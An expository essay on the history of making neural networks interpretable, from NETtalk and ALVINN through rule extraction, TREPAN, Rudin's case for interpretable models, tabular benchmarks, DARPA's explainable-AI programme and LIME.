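Sejnowski and Rosenberg wanted to know what regularities the network had found. They began with single hidden units, using a version trained on the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary. About a fifth of the units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious function, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. (Researchers now call a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic.)

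They then looked at all 80 hidden units together, calculating each unit's average activity for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k". This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering program repeatedly merged the most similar lists, producing a tree with similar pairings on neighbouring branches. The main division in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely.

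Some of this order could have come from the output units, because they encoded features of speech such as how high the tongue is in a vowel. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed that possibility by giving each sound its own output unit. Vowels and consonants still separated almost perfectly, and the vowels grouped by tongue position, although the network had received no information about it. Rosenberg later found much of the same order in the relationship between English vowels and their spellings, so the network could have learned it from that relationship.

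The two analyses differ in their finer groupings. In the joint paper, vowels group mainly by letter and consonants more by sound. In Rosenberg's, consonants tend to group by letter, with the sounds that "t" can stand for close together, while vowels group by sound. The networks had different output codes, and the researchers averaged over pairings of letters and sounds in one case and over sounds alone in the other. A clustering tree therefore reflects the analyst's choices as well as the network.

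Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained three networks from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not find units in different networks with the same function. Yet the clustering trees were the same apart from some details. They concluded that the stable properties of a network are found in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

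This was progress in explaining the model as a whole, but it did little to explain individual decisions. For example, the fact that NETtalk's vowels cluster together explains almost nothing about why it mispronounced a particular word. Rosenberg thought researchers could often understand a small network by inspecting its weights and activity directly, but that this became difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units and tens of thousands of weights.

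### A network that steered by the grass

ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's driving network at Carnegie Mellon University, was small enough to read in this way. It took a camera image of the road and chose a steering direction. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network* describes an image of 30 by 32 pixels, with every pixel connected to five hidden units, which fed 30 output units for different steering directions. That makes 4,950 connections. Pomerleau's *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992) reports that the system could learn to control a van from less than five minutes of a person's driving and that individual networks drove at up to 55 miles per hour.

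One network steered well on ordinary motorway images, but its average steering error more than doubled when a guardrail appeared on the left. Pomerleau judged that if it had been driving on that stretch, it would have left the road and crashed.

He found the cause by drawing the weights. Each hidden unit had one weight for every pixel, so he could lay them out as a picture, with white squares for pixels that excited the unit and black squares for pixels that inhibited it. The large weights were in the upper corners. During training, the upper left corner had always contained grass, which appeared as a dark triangle that grew as the vehicle moved left. The triangle's size was an excellent guide to steering on that road, and the network relied on it and largely ignored the middle and bottom of the image. The guardrail replaced the dark triangle with a bright one.

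Knowing the cause helped Pomerleau understand why an obvious remedy failed. Adding random noise to training images often keeps a network from relying on quirks of the examples, but here it made the steering worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the large patch of grass visible. He got better results with artificial disturbances that imitated temporary features of the scene.

In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), Pomerleau recalls a similar failure from 1991, when a self-driving vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He grabbed the wheel just in time. The network had again been using roadside grass as a guide.

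His method depended on a network with few hidden units, connected directly to the pixels, so that the weights made a recognisable picture. Even then, the pictures could be misleading. One unit looked like a detector for a road on the left, and it did support a sharp left turn, but it also responded weakly to a road slightly to the right and weakly supported a right turn. In networks trained on roads of a fixed width, the most common kind of hidden unit responded to one to three road positions.

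### Who used the name, and why

By 1992 the label was common enough for Pomerleau to argue against it on the first page of his thesis. He makes it a central claim that "Artificial neural networks are not just black boxes" because people can analyse and understand their internal representations. He later describes a frequent criticism, without naming the critics, that the approach may work but is of little use because nobody understands how or why. He disagrees that a black-box solution is useless, but agrees that understanding matters, especially in driving, where a mistake can be catastrophic and people need to know in advance when a system is likely to fail.

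The question had already reached a wider public by August 1989, when the computing magazine *BYTE* published *What's hidden in the hidden units?* (Touretzky and Pomerleau, 1989). Interest also extended beyond robots. *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques* (Dix, 1991) treats credit vetting as an established use of neural networks, so the loan example has been realistic since at least 1991. Dix argues that people need a thorough theoretical understanding of such techniques to assess how they affect others.

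Craven and Shavlik write in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that people seldom used neural networks to search large databases for patterns, partly because trained networks were incomprehensible. Dybowski and Gant discuss the "so-called 'black-box' aspect" of networks in their introduction to a book on clinical applications. The book also has a chapter on extracting rules from networks.

Engineers also kept the older, neutral meaning of the phrase. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik count it as an advantage that their method for finding out what a network does "simply uses the network as a black box" to answer queries. They mean that the method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any network whatever its internal design.

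### Extracting rules from the weights

In 1988, Stephen Gallant described an early way to get MYCIN-style answers from a neural network. In his connectionist expert systems, a trained network replaced the rule base. When a user asked for a reason, the program built a rule for that case. It collected the known facts that had pushed a unit towards its result, starting with the most influential, until no combination of the other facts could have reversed that result.

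The loan scorecard, I − D − 2M + 0.5, shows how this works. The refused applicant has no steady income, but that alone does not guarantee refusal, because someone without one can still score 0.5. Adding the applicant's large debt limits the score to at most −0.5, whatever the payment record. The program can therefore print the rule "IF no steady income AND large debt THEN refuse". For an applicant with missed payments, those alone are enough for refusal. The program derives these rules from the weights rather than retrieving them from storage as MYCIN did, but they are equally true of the decision.

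When a network has hidden units, this kind of method explains an output in terms of the hidden units and then each hidden unit in terms of the inputs. This helps if the hidden units stand for something with a name, such as a disease, but otherwise the intermediate rules make little sense. In the original loan network, for example, h2 is above zero if the applicant has a steady income or has missed payments, which would be hard to justify as a step in a lending decision.

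Craven and Shavlik identify another problem with the methods of Gallant and several others, which is the assumption that each hidden unit is close to a simple on-off switch. Treating h1 as a switch would destroy the loan network's decision, because h1 is above zero for seven of the eight possible applicants and the decision depends on the differences between 1, 2, 3 and 4.

These methods also produced only rules whose conditions must all hold, and describing a network can take an enormous number of them. For example, a network that outputs yes when at least 16 of 30 facts are true needs 145,422,675 such rules, one for each choice of 16 facts. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik avoided this problem by extracting M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N listed conditions to hold, so a single rule can describe the same network.

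Their method starts with a network built from an expert's rules and then improved by training, so its hidden units already have meanings. It groups the weights entering each unit by size and replaces every weight in a group with the group's average. It then discards groups too weak to affect the result, retrains the units' thresholds, and writes a rule for each unit that states how many of its inputs must be on. Suppose a unit has four yes-or-no inputs with weights of 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1, and switches on when its total exceeds 5. The three large weights average 3, and the small one is discarded because it can't change the result. Two large inputs give 6 and one gives only 3, so the rule is "at least 2 of these 3".

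This approach gives compact rules, but only for networks that suit it. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) points out that many extraction methods depend on special architectures, starting weights or training procedures to keep the network's internal structure orderly. In an ordinary backpropagation network with a distributed representation, individual hidden units typically do not stand for clear logical entities, so examining them one by one may not yield meaningful rules.

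By 1995 there were enough methods for extracting rules from neural networks that Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a survey of them. They called a method decompositional if it works through the network's individual units, pedagogical if it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, and eclectic if it mixes the two. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* describes their four criteria for judging the extracted rules as among the most influential of the period. Accuracy is how often the rules give the right answer, and fidelity is how often they give the network's answer, right or wrong. Rules are consistent if repeated training runs produce rule sets that classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility is usually measured by the number and length of the rules.

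### Extracting rules by asking questions

A network can be queried even when its weights are hard to interpret. For the loan network, eight queries cover every possible applicant. With the values of I, D and M written in that order, the network approves 000, 100 and 110. The cases 000 and 100 differ only in income, so income does not matter when there is no large debt and no missed payments. Likewise, 100 and 110 differ only in debt, so debt does not matter when there is a steady income and no missed payments. These comparisons recover the bank's two approval rules without examining the weights.

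Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of queries. With 30 facts there are about 1.07 billion cases, which would take about twelve days at a thousand queries a second. With 60 facts it would take about 37 million years. Facts with many possible values, such as an exact income, increase the number of cases even more.

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, therefore asks a limited number of questions and accepts an approximate answer. It produces a decision tree, in which a person starts at the top, answers a question at each node and follows the branches to a result. TREPAN builds the tree like this:

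1. It runs the training cases through the network and labels them with the network's answers instead of the correct ones. The aim is to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
2. It chooses the node with the most room for improvement, measured as reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A node with a reach of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One with a reach of 0.1 and a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.
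3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases arrive at the node, it invents more that satisfy all the conditions on the way there and gets the network's answers for them.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to improve the question by turning it into an M-of-N condition, adding one item at a time and either keeping M the same or raising it by one.
5. It ends a branch when it is highly confident that nearly all cases there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

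The invented cases are an important advance because TREPAN can always generate more of them, while an ordinary tree-building program has fewer examples at each step down the tree and so often chooses the lower questions badly. But TREPAN draws the value of each feature separately, so some invented cases may combine values that never occur together in reality, and the tree may use some of its questions to match the network on those cases.

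For the loan network, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, these steps lead to a tree with two questions, which is the original lending rule in its shortest form. The first question is whether the applicant has missed payments; if so, the bank refuses. The second is whether the applicant has a steady income, no large debt, or both; if so, the bank approves.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four real problems: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (the places in DNA where the copying of a gene starts), finding protein-coding parts of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees directly from the data. The first four columns of figures below are theirs. The last is calculated from them, using the fact that each task has only two possible answers.

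| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

On every task, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree built directly from the data, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. The extracted tree was between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the network itself. So a person who wanted a readable model could get a more accurate one by training a network first and extracting a tree from it.

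The trees look weaker as explanations of the network. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed in 14.3% of cases. Their accuracies imply that the network was right and the tree wrong in about 8.7% of cases, and that the reverse was true in about 5.7%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree repeated only about 40% of its errors. Someone using the tree to find out why the network had made a mistake would usually find that the tree had not made it. Fidelity was as high as 85.7% partly because most cases are easy and both models get them right.

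High fidelity would not show how the network reaches its answers either. Fidelity is a useful measure of how well the tree predicts those answers, but it compares only outputs, and the two loan networks agree on every applicant although their hidden units do different things.

TREPAN's trees were small, averaging between 9 and 12 questions. For protein coding, its tree had 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5. TREPAN's questions were harder to read, because an M-of-N question can list several conditions. Craven and Shavlik counted questions and conditions and argued that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they did not test this on readers.

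### Is there always a short set of rules?

TREPAN's 15-question limit keeps the tree readable but reduces its fidelity to the network. A perfect method would find the shortest set of rules that matches the network exactly, but Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that this problem is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore also provide a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which none is known.

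A simple network shows why this is difficult. Each hidden unit checks one requirement, such as "A or B or not C", and the network outputs "yes" only if all the requirements hold. Determining whether any input can produce a "yes" therefore means determining whether all the requirements can hold together, which is a classic hard problem. A complete list of the network's rules for "yes" would settle the question immediately, because the list would be empty if the requirements could not all hold.

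Golea's result concerns the worst case. Unless problems thought to be hard turn out to have efficient solutions, no exact procedure is efficient for every network. The networks people actually train may be easier, and a method like TREPAN may still find a good approximation. Even the shortest set of rules, however, may be too long for a person to read.

In their 1997 paper *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?*, José Manuel Benítez, Juan Luis Castro and Ignacio Requena answered no, because they could translate a common type of network exactly into fuzzy rules. A fuzzy rule has conditions that can hold to any degree between 0 and 1, so an applicant's debt might count as "large" to degree 0.7.

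Their proof uses a property of the S-shaped activation function common at the time, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part separately and combining the results a and b like this:

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

They could therefore split a hidden unit's weighted sum into conditions, one for each input, joined by this new operator. Each hidden unit becomes a rule, and the rules together give exactly the network's output.

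Suppose h1 in the loan network used the S-shaped function. For the refused applicant, the four parts of its sum are 0 for income, −1 for debt, 0 for missed payments and the constant 2. The function turns these into degrees of 0.5, 0.27, 0.5 and 0.88, which combine to 0.73. The function also gives 0.73 when applied to the total of 1, so the translation is exact.

It is much less clear that the rule is easier to understand than the sum. The new operator, which differs from both "and" and "or", combines two degrees of 0.9 into 0.99, and degrees of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.5. It adds up evidence for and against, which the network was already doing. The conditions can also be odd. If a condition clearly holds when its degree reaches 0.9, the debt condition in h1 clearly holds only when D is below about −2.2, but D can only be 0 or 1.

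In *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules* (2002), Castro and Benítez worked with Mantas to extend their own method. They added another new operator, which produces rules that fit the range of values the inputs can take. The 1997 rules already matched the network exactly, so the revision could improve their meaning to a reader but not their fidelity.

Even when the rules' conditions make sense, the size of the translation is a problem. A network with NETtalk's dimensions would translate into 80 rules with 203 conditions each. Most of MYCIN's rules failed in any one consultation, so an explanation could leave them out, but in the fuzzy translation every rule applies to every case to some degree. An exact explanation of one sound would therefore have to include all 80 rules.

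## Does an accurate model have to be opaque? The dispute since 2001

Extracting rules from a network is worthwhile only if the network predicts better than a model people could have read directly. In the TREPAN tests of the 1990s, the networks did so on all four tasks. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) claimed that this was generally true: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. Researchers who worked with medical and criminal records later replied that many problems involve no such conflict.

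Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his preferred method, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees from the same data, with some random choices in each, and combines their predictions by vote. On each of ten data sets, the forest made fewer errors than a single tree. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes.

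He advised getting an accurate model first and then studying it, because a simple model can give a clear but wrong picture. One of his examples uses records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables each. He fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. Judging by the weights, variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a model with only those two was wrong in 22.9% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the full model. An earlier analyst had picked variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 as important.

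### The pneumonia models

The best-known case for the other side comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods using the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

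Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because about 10% of the patients died, so a program that labelled everyone low-risk would be right 90% of the time and useless. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, therefore made their rule-learning program treat a death in the low-risk group as a worse mistake than an unnecessary admission. When they weighted such a death 30 times as heavily, the rules put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group, of whom 15 died. This met the doctors' target death rate of about 1%, although the rules classified only 44.6% of all patients correctly.

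*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. On one data set neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients their lead was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues used a different measure, the death rate among patients whom a model expected to survive, and found all eight models within 1% of one another. The size of the neural networks' advantage therefore depended on the data and the measure.

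On one of the data sets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know the opposite is true, but the rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A program that used this rule to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

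Logistic regression had picked up the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They were sure the networks had picked it up too, and they knew ways to fix that, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried about patterns nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so looked safer than they were. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression.

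This was a reasonable decision, but the case does not show that readable models reveal every danger. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the data contained similar misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The 1990s rules covered neither, and researchers noticed the patterns only when they fitted a newer kind of model. The claim about the networks was also an inference. Researchers could have tested it by switching the asthma entry on and off and comparing the outputs, but that test works only for a variable they already suspect.

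These records covered only hospital patients, so no model could have learned from them what happens to asthma patients at home. Ambrosino and colleagues had identified this limitation in 1995. Doctors recognised from their knowledge of asthma that the asthma rule was dangerous.

### Additive models

The newer model was a generalised additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

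log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. β₀ is a baseline, each fᵢ is the curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of variables that act together, such as age and cancer. The loan scorecard is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that bend can follow the data more closely. In the pneumonia model, risk is flat up to age 50, rises slowly to 66, climbs steeply to 90 and then levels off.

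A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a probability of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If a patient's other terms cancel out, the total is −0.85, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. A doctor can read each of these contributions off a graph.

The pneumonia model had 46 single curves and 10 pairs, which the program selected from 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues' table does not include the neural network. A lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the network at about 0.86, so on these data a readable model did about as well as the network the project had rejected.

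The asthma pattern appeared again, but an expert could now delete that term or redraw it. Deleting it does not shift the average prediction, because the program centres every curve on zero. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. Whether such a pattern is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

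### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, went further than Caruana, arguing that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She mainly criticised post-hoc explanations that come from a second, simpler model, as with TREPAN's trees and later tools such as LIME.

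She argues that if the simple model always agrees with the black box, nobody needs the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, she says, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people cannot trust any of them without knowing which.

The claim about perfect agreement holds only for explanations of a whole model, where the bank could delete the loan network and keep its lending rule. The rule that Gallant's method derives for the refused applicant is exactly true, but it explains a single decision and could not replace the network because it doesn't cover applicants in other situations. For a large network, it is also hard to prove that such a rule always holds.

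The claim about imperfect agreement is stronger than the 10% suggests, because the disagreements may fall where an explanation matters most. TREPAN's promoter tree, for example, repeated fewer than half of the network's errors. So a person harmed by a wrong decision is especially likely to get a wrong explanation.

Rudin adds that a simple model can match another model's outputs without using the same information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so race could help predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

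As an alternative to COMPAS, she offers a list of three rules for predicting an arrest within two years:

- IF aged 18 to 20 and male THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE IF aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences THEN predict arrest.
- ELSE IF more than three prior offences THEN predict arrest.
- Otherwise predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida, by looking for the smallest value of

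share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other list does better without trying every possible list, and here it took less than a minute. The list's rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

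This is good evidence that courts do not need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy. A credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO in 2018 is a better test. FICO asked for black boxes with explanations, but Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

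Readable models can also lead to better data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

### The argument from many good models

Rudin's explanation for these results builds on an observation by Breiman. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations usually predict almost equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. He used it to argue against statisticians who assumed that the equation they had fitted described how nature works. Rudin concludes that if many different models are about equally good,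 at least one of them is probably simple.

This argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects one when a problem is noisy, meaning that identical facts can lead to different outcomes. For example, of two people with the same record, one may be arrested again and the other not. Complex models then tend to fit accidents in the training data, so simpler ones do about as well. Recognising objects in photographs is not noisy in this sense, since a photo of a chair always shows a chair, and extra complexity can keep improving accuracy.

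Breiman's results fit this fairly well. The forest removed almost three quarters of a single tree's errors on letters but hardly any on diabetes. An exception is a data set on types of glass, where the forest did much better (22.0% errors) than a single tree (30.4%). Rudin also points out that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 method that does not search for the best tree overall. Breiman's table may therefore exaggerate the accuracy lost by using a readable model.

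Having many good models also has a drawback. Using two equally accurate rule lists, a bank could refuse the same loan applicant for different reasons, or refuse her under one list and approve her under the other. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, but the applicant may reasonably ask why the bank chose the one that led to her refusal.

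Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also proposed a milder rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to defend because it does not assume an answer to whether accurate models have to be opaque.

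### How large the accuracy gap is now

For data in tables, *TabArena* (2025) provides a broad comparison. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a current version of Caruana's additive models. These figures are for tuned models, with several versions of each combined:

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Error reduction still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
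| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear | Weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

The last column shows how much lower the error would be, on average, with the best model for each data set. Elo ratings, which come from chess, reflect how often one model beats another and count a tiny win the same as a large one. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. By the same formula, RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83% of data sets, and the EBM should beat the linear model on about 90%. So there is a gap, but much of the accuracy that seems to be lost to readability is lost to using straight lines.

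The most accurate models have since moved further ahead. Tabular foundation models are networks trained on many tables in advance, so they can make predictions for a new table from its examples without further training. *TabTune* (2025) puts them typically 2 to 4 percentage points above boosted trees. On the TabArena leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), one of them, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1957, though ratings from different dates are only roughly comparable because they depend on which models take part. These results are evidence against Rudin's statement in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. She could reply that an average over 51 data sets hides the noisy ones on which a simple model does just as well.

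Some researchers are trying to make the networks themselves easier to read. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable network that beat other interpretable models on nearly all its test data sets and either matched boosted trees or fell slightly behind them. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last layer of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known answers. The modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 data sets. A bank using it could see which past borrowers counted most towards a decision, but not why the earlier layers treated them as similar to the applicant.

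Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate for images and language, and that a short rule about individual pixels would make no sense. For images, she recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. One identifies a clay-colored sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with examples from known sparrows and adding up the similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. They show which parts were compared, but the measure of similarity is learned in training and can be as hard to understand as any other network. For language, no rule list or additive model short enough to read comes close to what current chatbots can do.

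### Whether people can use a readable model

A model made entirely of readable parts can also be too long to read. Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. Caruana and colleagues ran into this problem when they predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their additive model was as accurate as boosted trees (both had an AUC of about 0.78), but it had more than 4,000 terms. They presented it one patient at a time, showing the six terms that added most to that patient's risk.

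Rudin answers that the reason for a single decision can be short even when the model is long. If a bank has hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, an applicant refused under one of them needs to hear only that one. This works for refusals, but an approved applicant has avoided every rule, so the complete reason for the approval is as long as the list. Anyone checking the model for a rule like the asthma one would also have to read the whole list.

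Even a very short model may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. In the main comparisons, participants saw the same prediction for a given apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

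In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the lack of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

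In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. As before, seeing the weights made participants worse at correcting the model if they got no warning, but it made no significant difference if they were warned.

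The participants were members of the public using one simple model, so the results may not carry over to doctors or bank staff. The participants also judged one case at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers were examining a whole model before anyone used it. Readable weights did help with that kind of work in the apartment study. The researchers could see how much each bathroom added to the model's price estimate, so they knew what sort of apartment it would misprice.

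## Explaining trained networks from the outside, since 2016

A bank that keeps its neural network can still try to explain the network's decisions by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. TREPAN did this in the 1990s to describe whole networks. The best-known methods of the past ten years, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, explain one decision at a time. They appeared as "explainable AI" was becoming the name of a research field.

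### A training game and a military programme

The term "Explainable AI" comes from work on *Full Spectrum Command*, a computer game in which US Army captains practised commanding about 120 soldiers in urban combat. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) used the term for the part of the game that answered questions after a mission. The captain could replay the battle, click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions, such as what the soldier's platoon was trying to do. The program answered from a log of up to tens of thousands of records. It could report that a platoon secured a building's perimeter before assaulting it, but not why that sequence was sensible. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN. The developers removed questions about smaller units, partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did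 not match Army doctrine.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, adopted the name for a much larger programme on machine learning, which it announced in August 2016 and launched in May 2017. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists the questions that users of machine-learning systems needed answered, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?"

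DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the programme's two aims as producing models that were easier to explain but still predicted well, and helping people understand, "appropriately trust" and manage AI systems. Appropriate trust includes knowing when not to rely on a system, so an explanation that merely reassured people would not meet the second aim.

DARPA's explainable AI program had two tracks. In data analysis, a system picked out items of interest from large collections of video, images and text, and an analyst decided which to pursue. In autonomy, a system learned to carry out simulated missions, for example with a drone, and explained its behaviour afterwards so that an operator could decide which tasks to give it next. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams that built systems and another that studied the psychology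 of explanation. Some teams changed how networks learn, some developed interpretable models, and some probed finished models from outside. Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. They were to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system, did their task better and trusted the system at the right times.

Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports that 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies by July 2021. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved participants' work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and could make it worse if they took a lot of effort to interpret. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting a bad estimate, so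 the benefit probably depends on what the explanation draws attention to. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a small model that imitates a large one near a single case. It comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and works like this:

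1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. Create thousands of variations by removing some of the parts at random.
3. Run every variation through the model and record its output.
4. Give each variation a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Close variations count most.
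5. Choose a few parts, perhaps ten, and find the weighted sum of them that best matches the recorded outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

f is the model being explained, z is a variation, z′ lists the parts z keeps, and πₓ(z) is the weight of z from step 4. L measures how badly g imitates f near the case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity.

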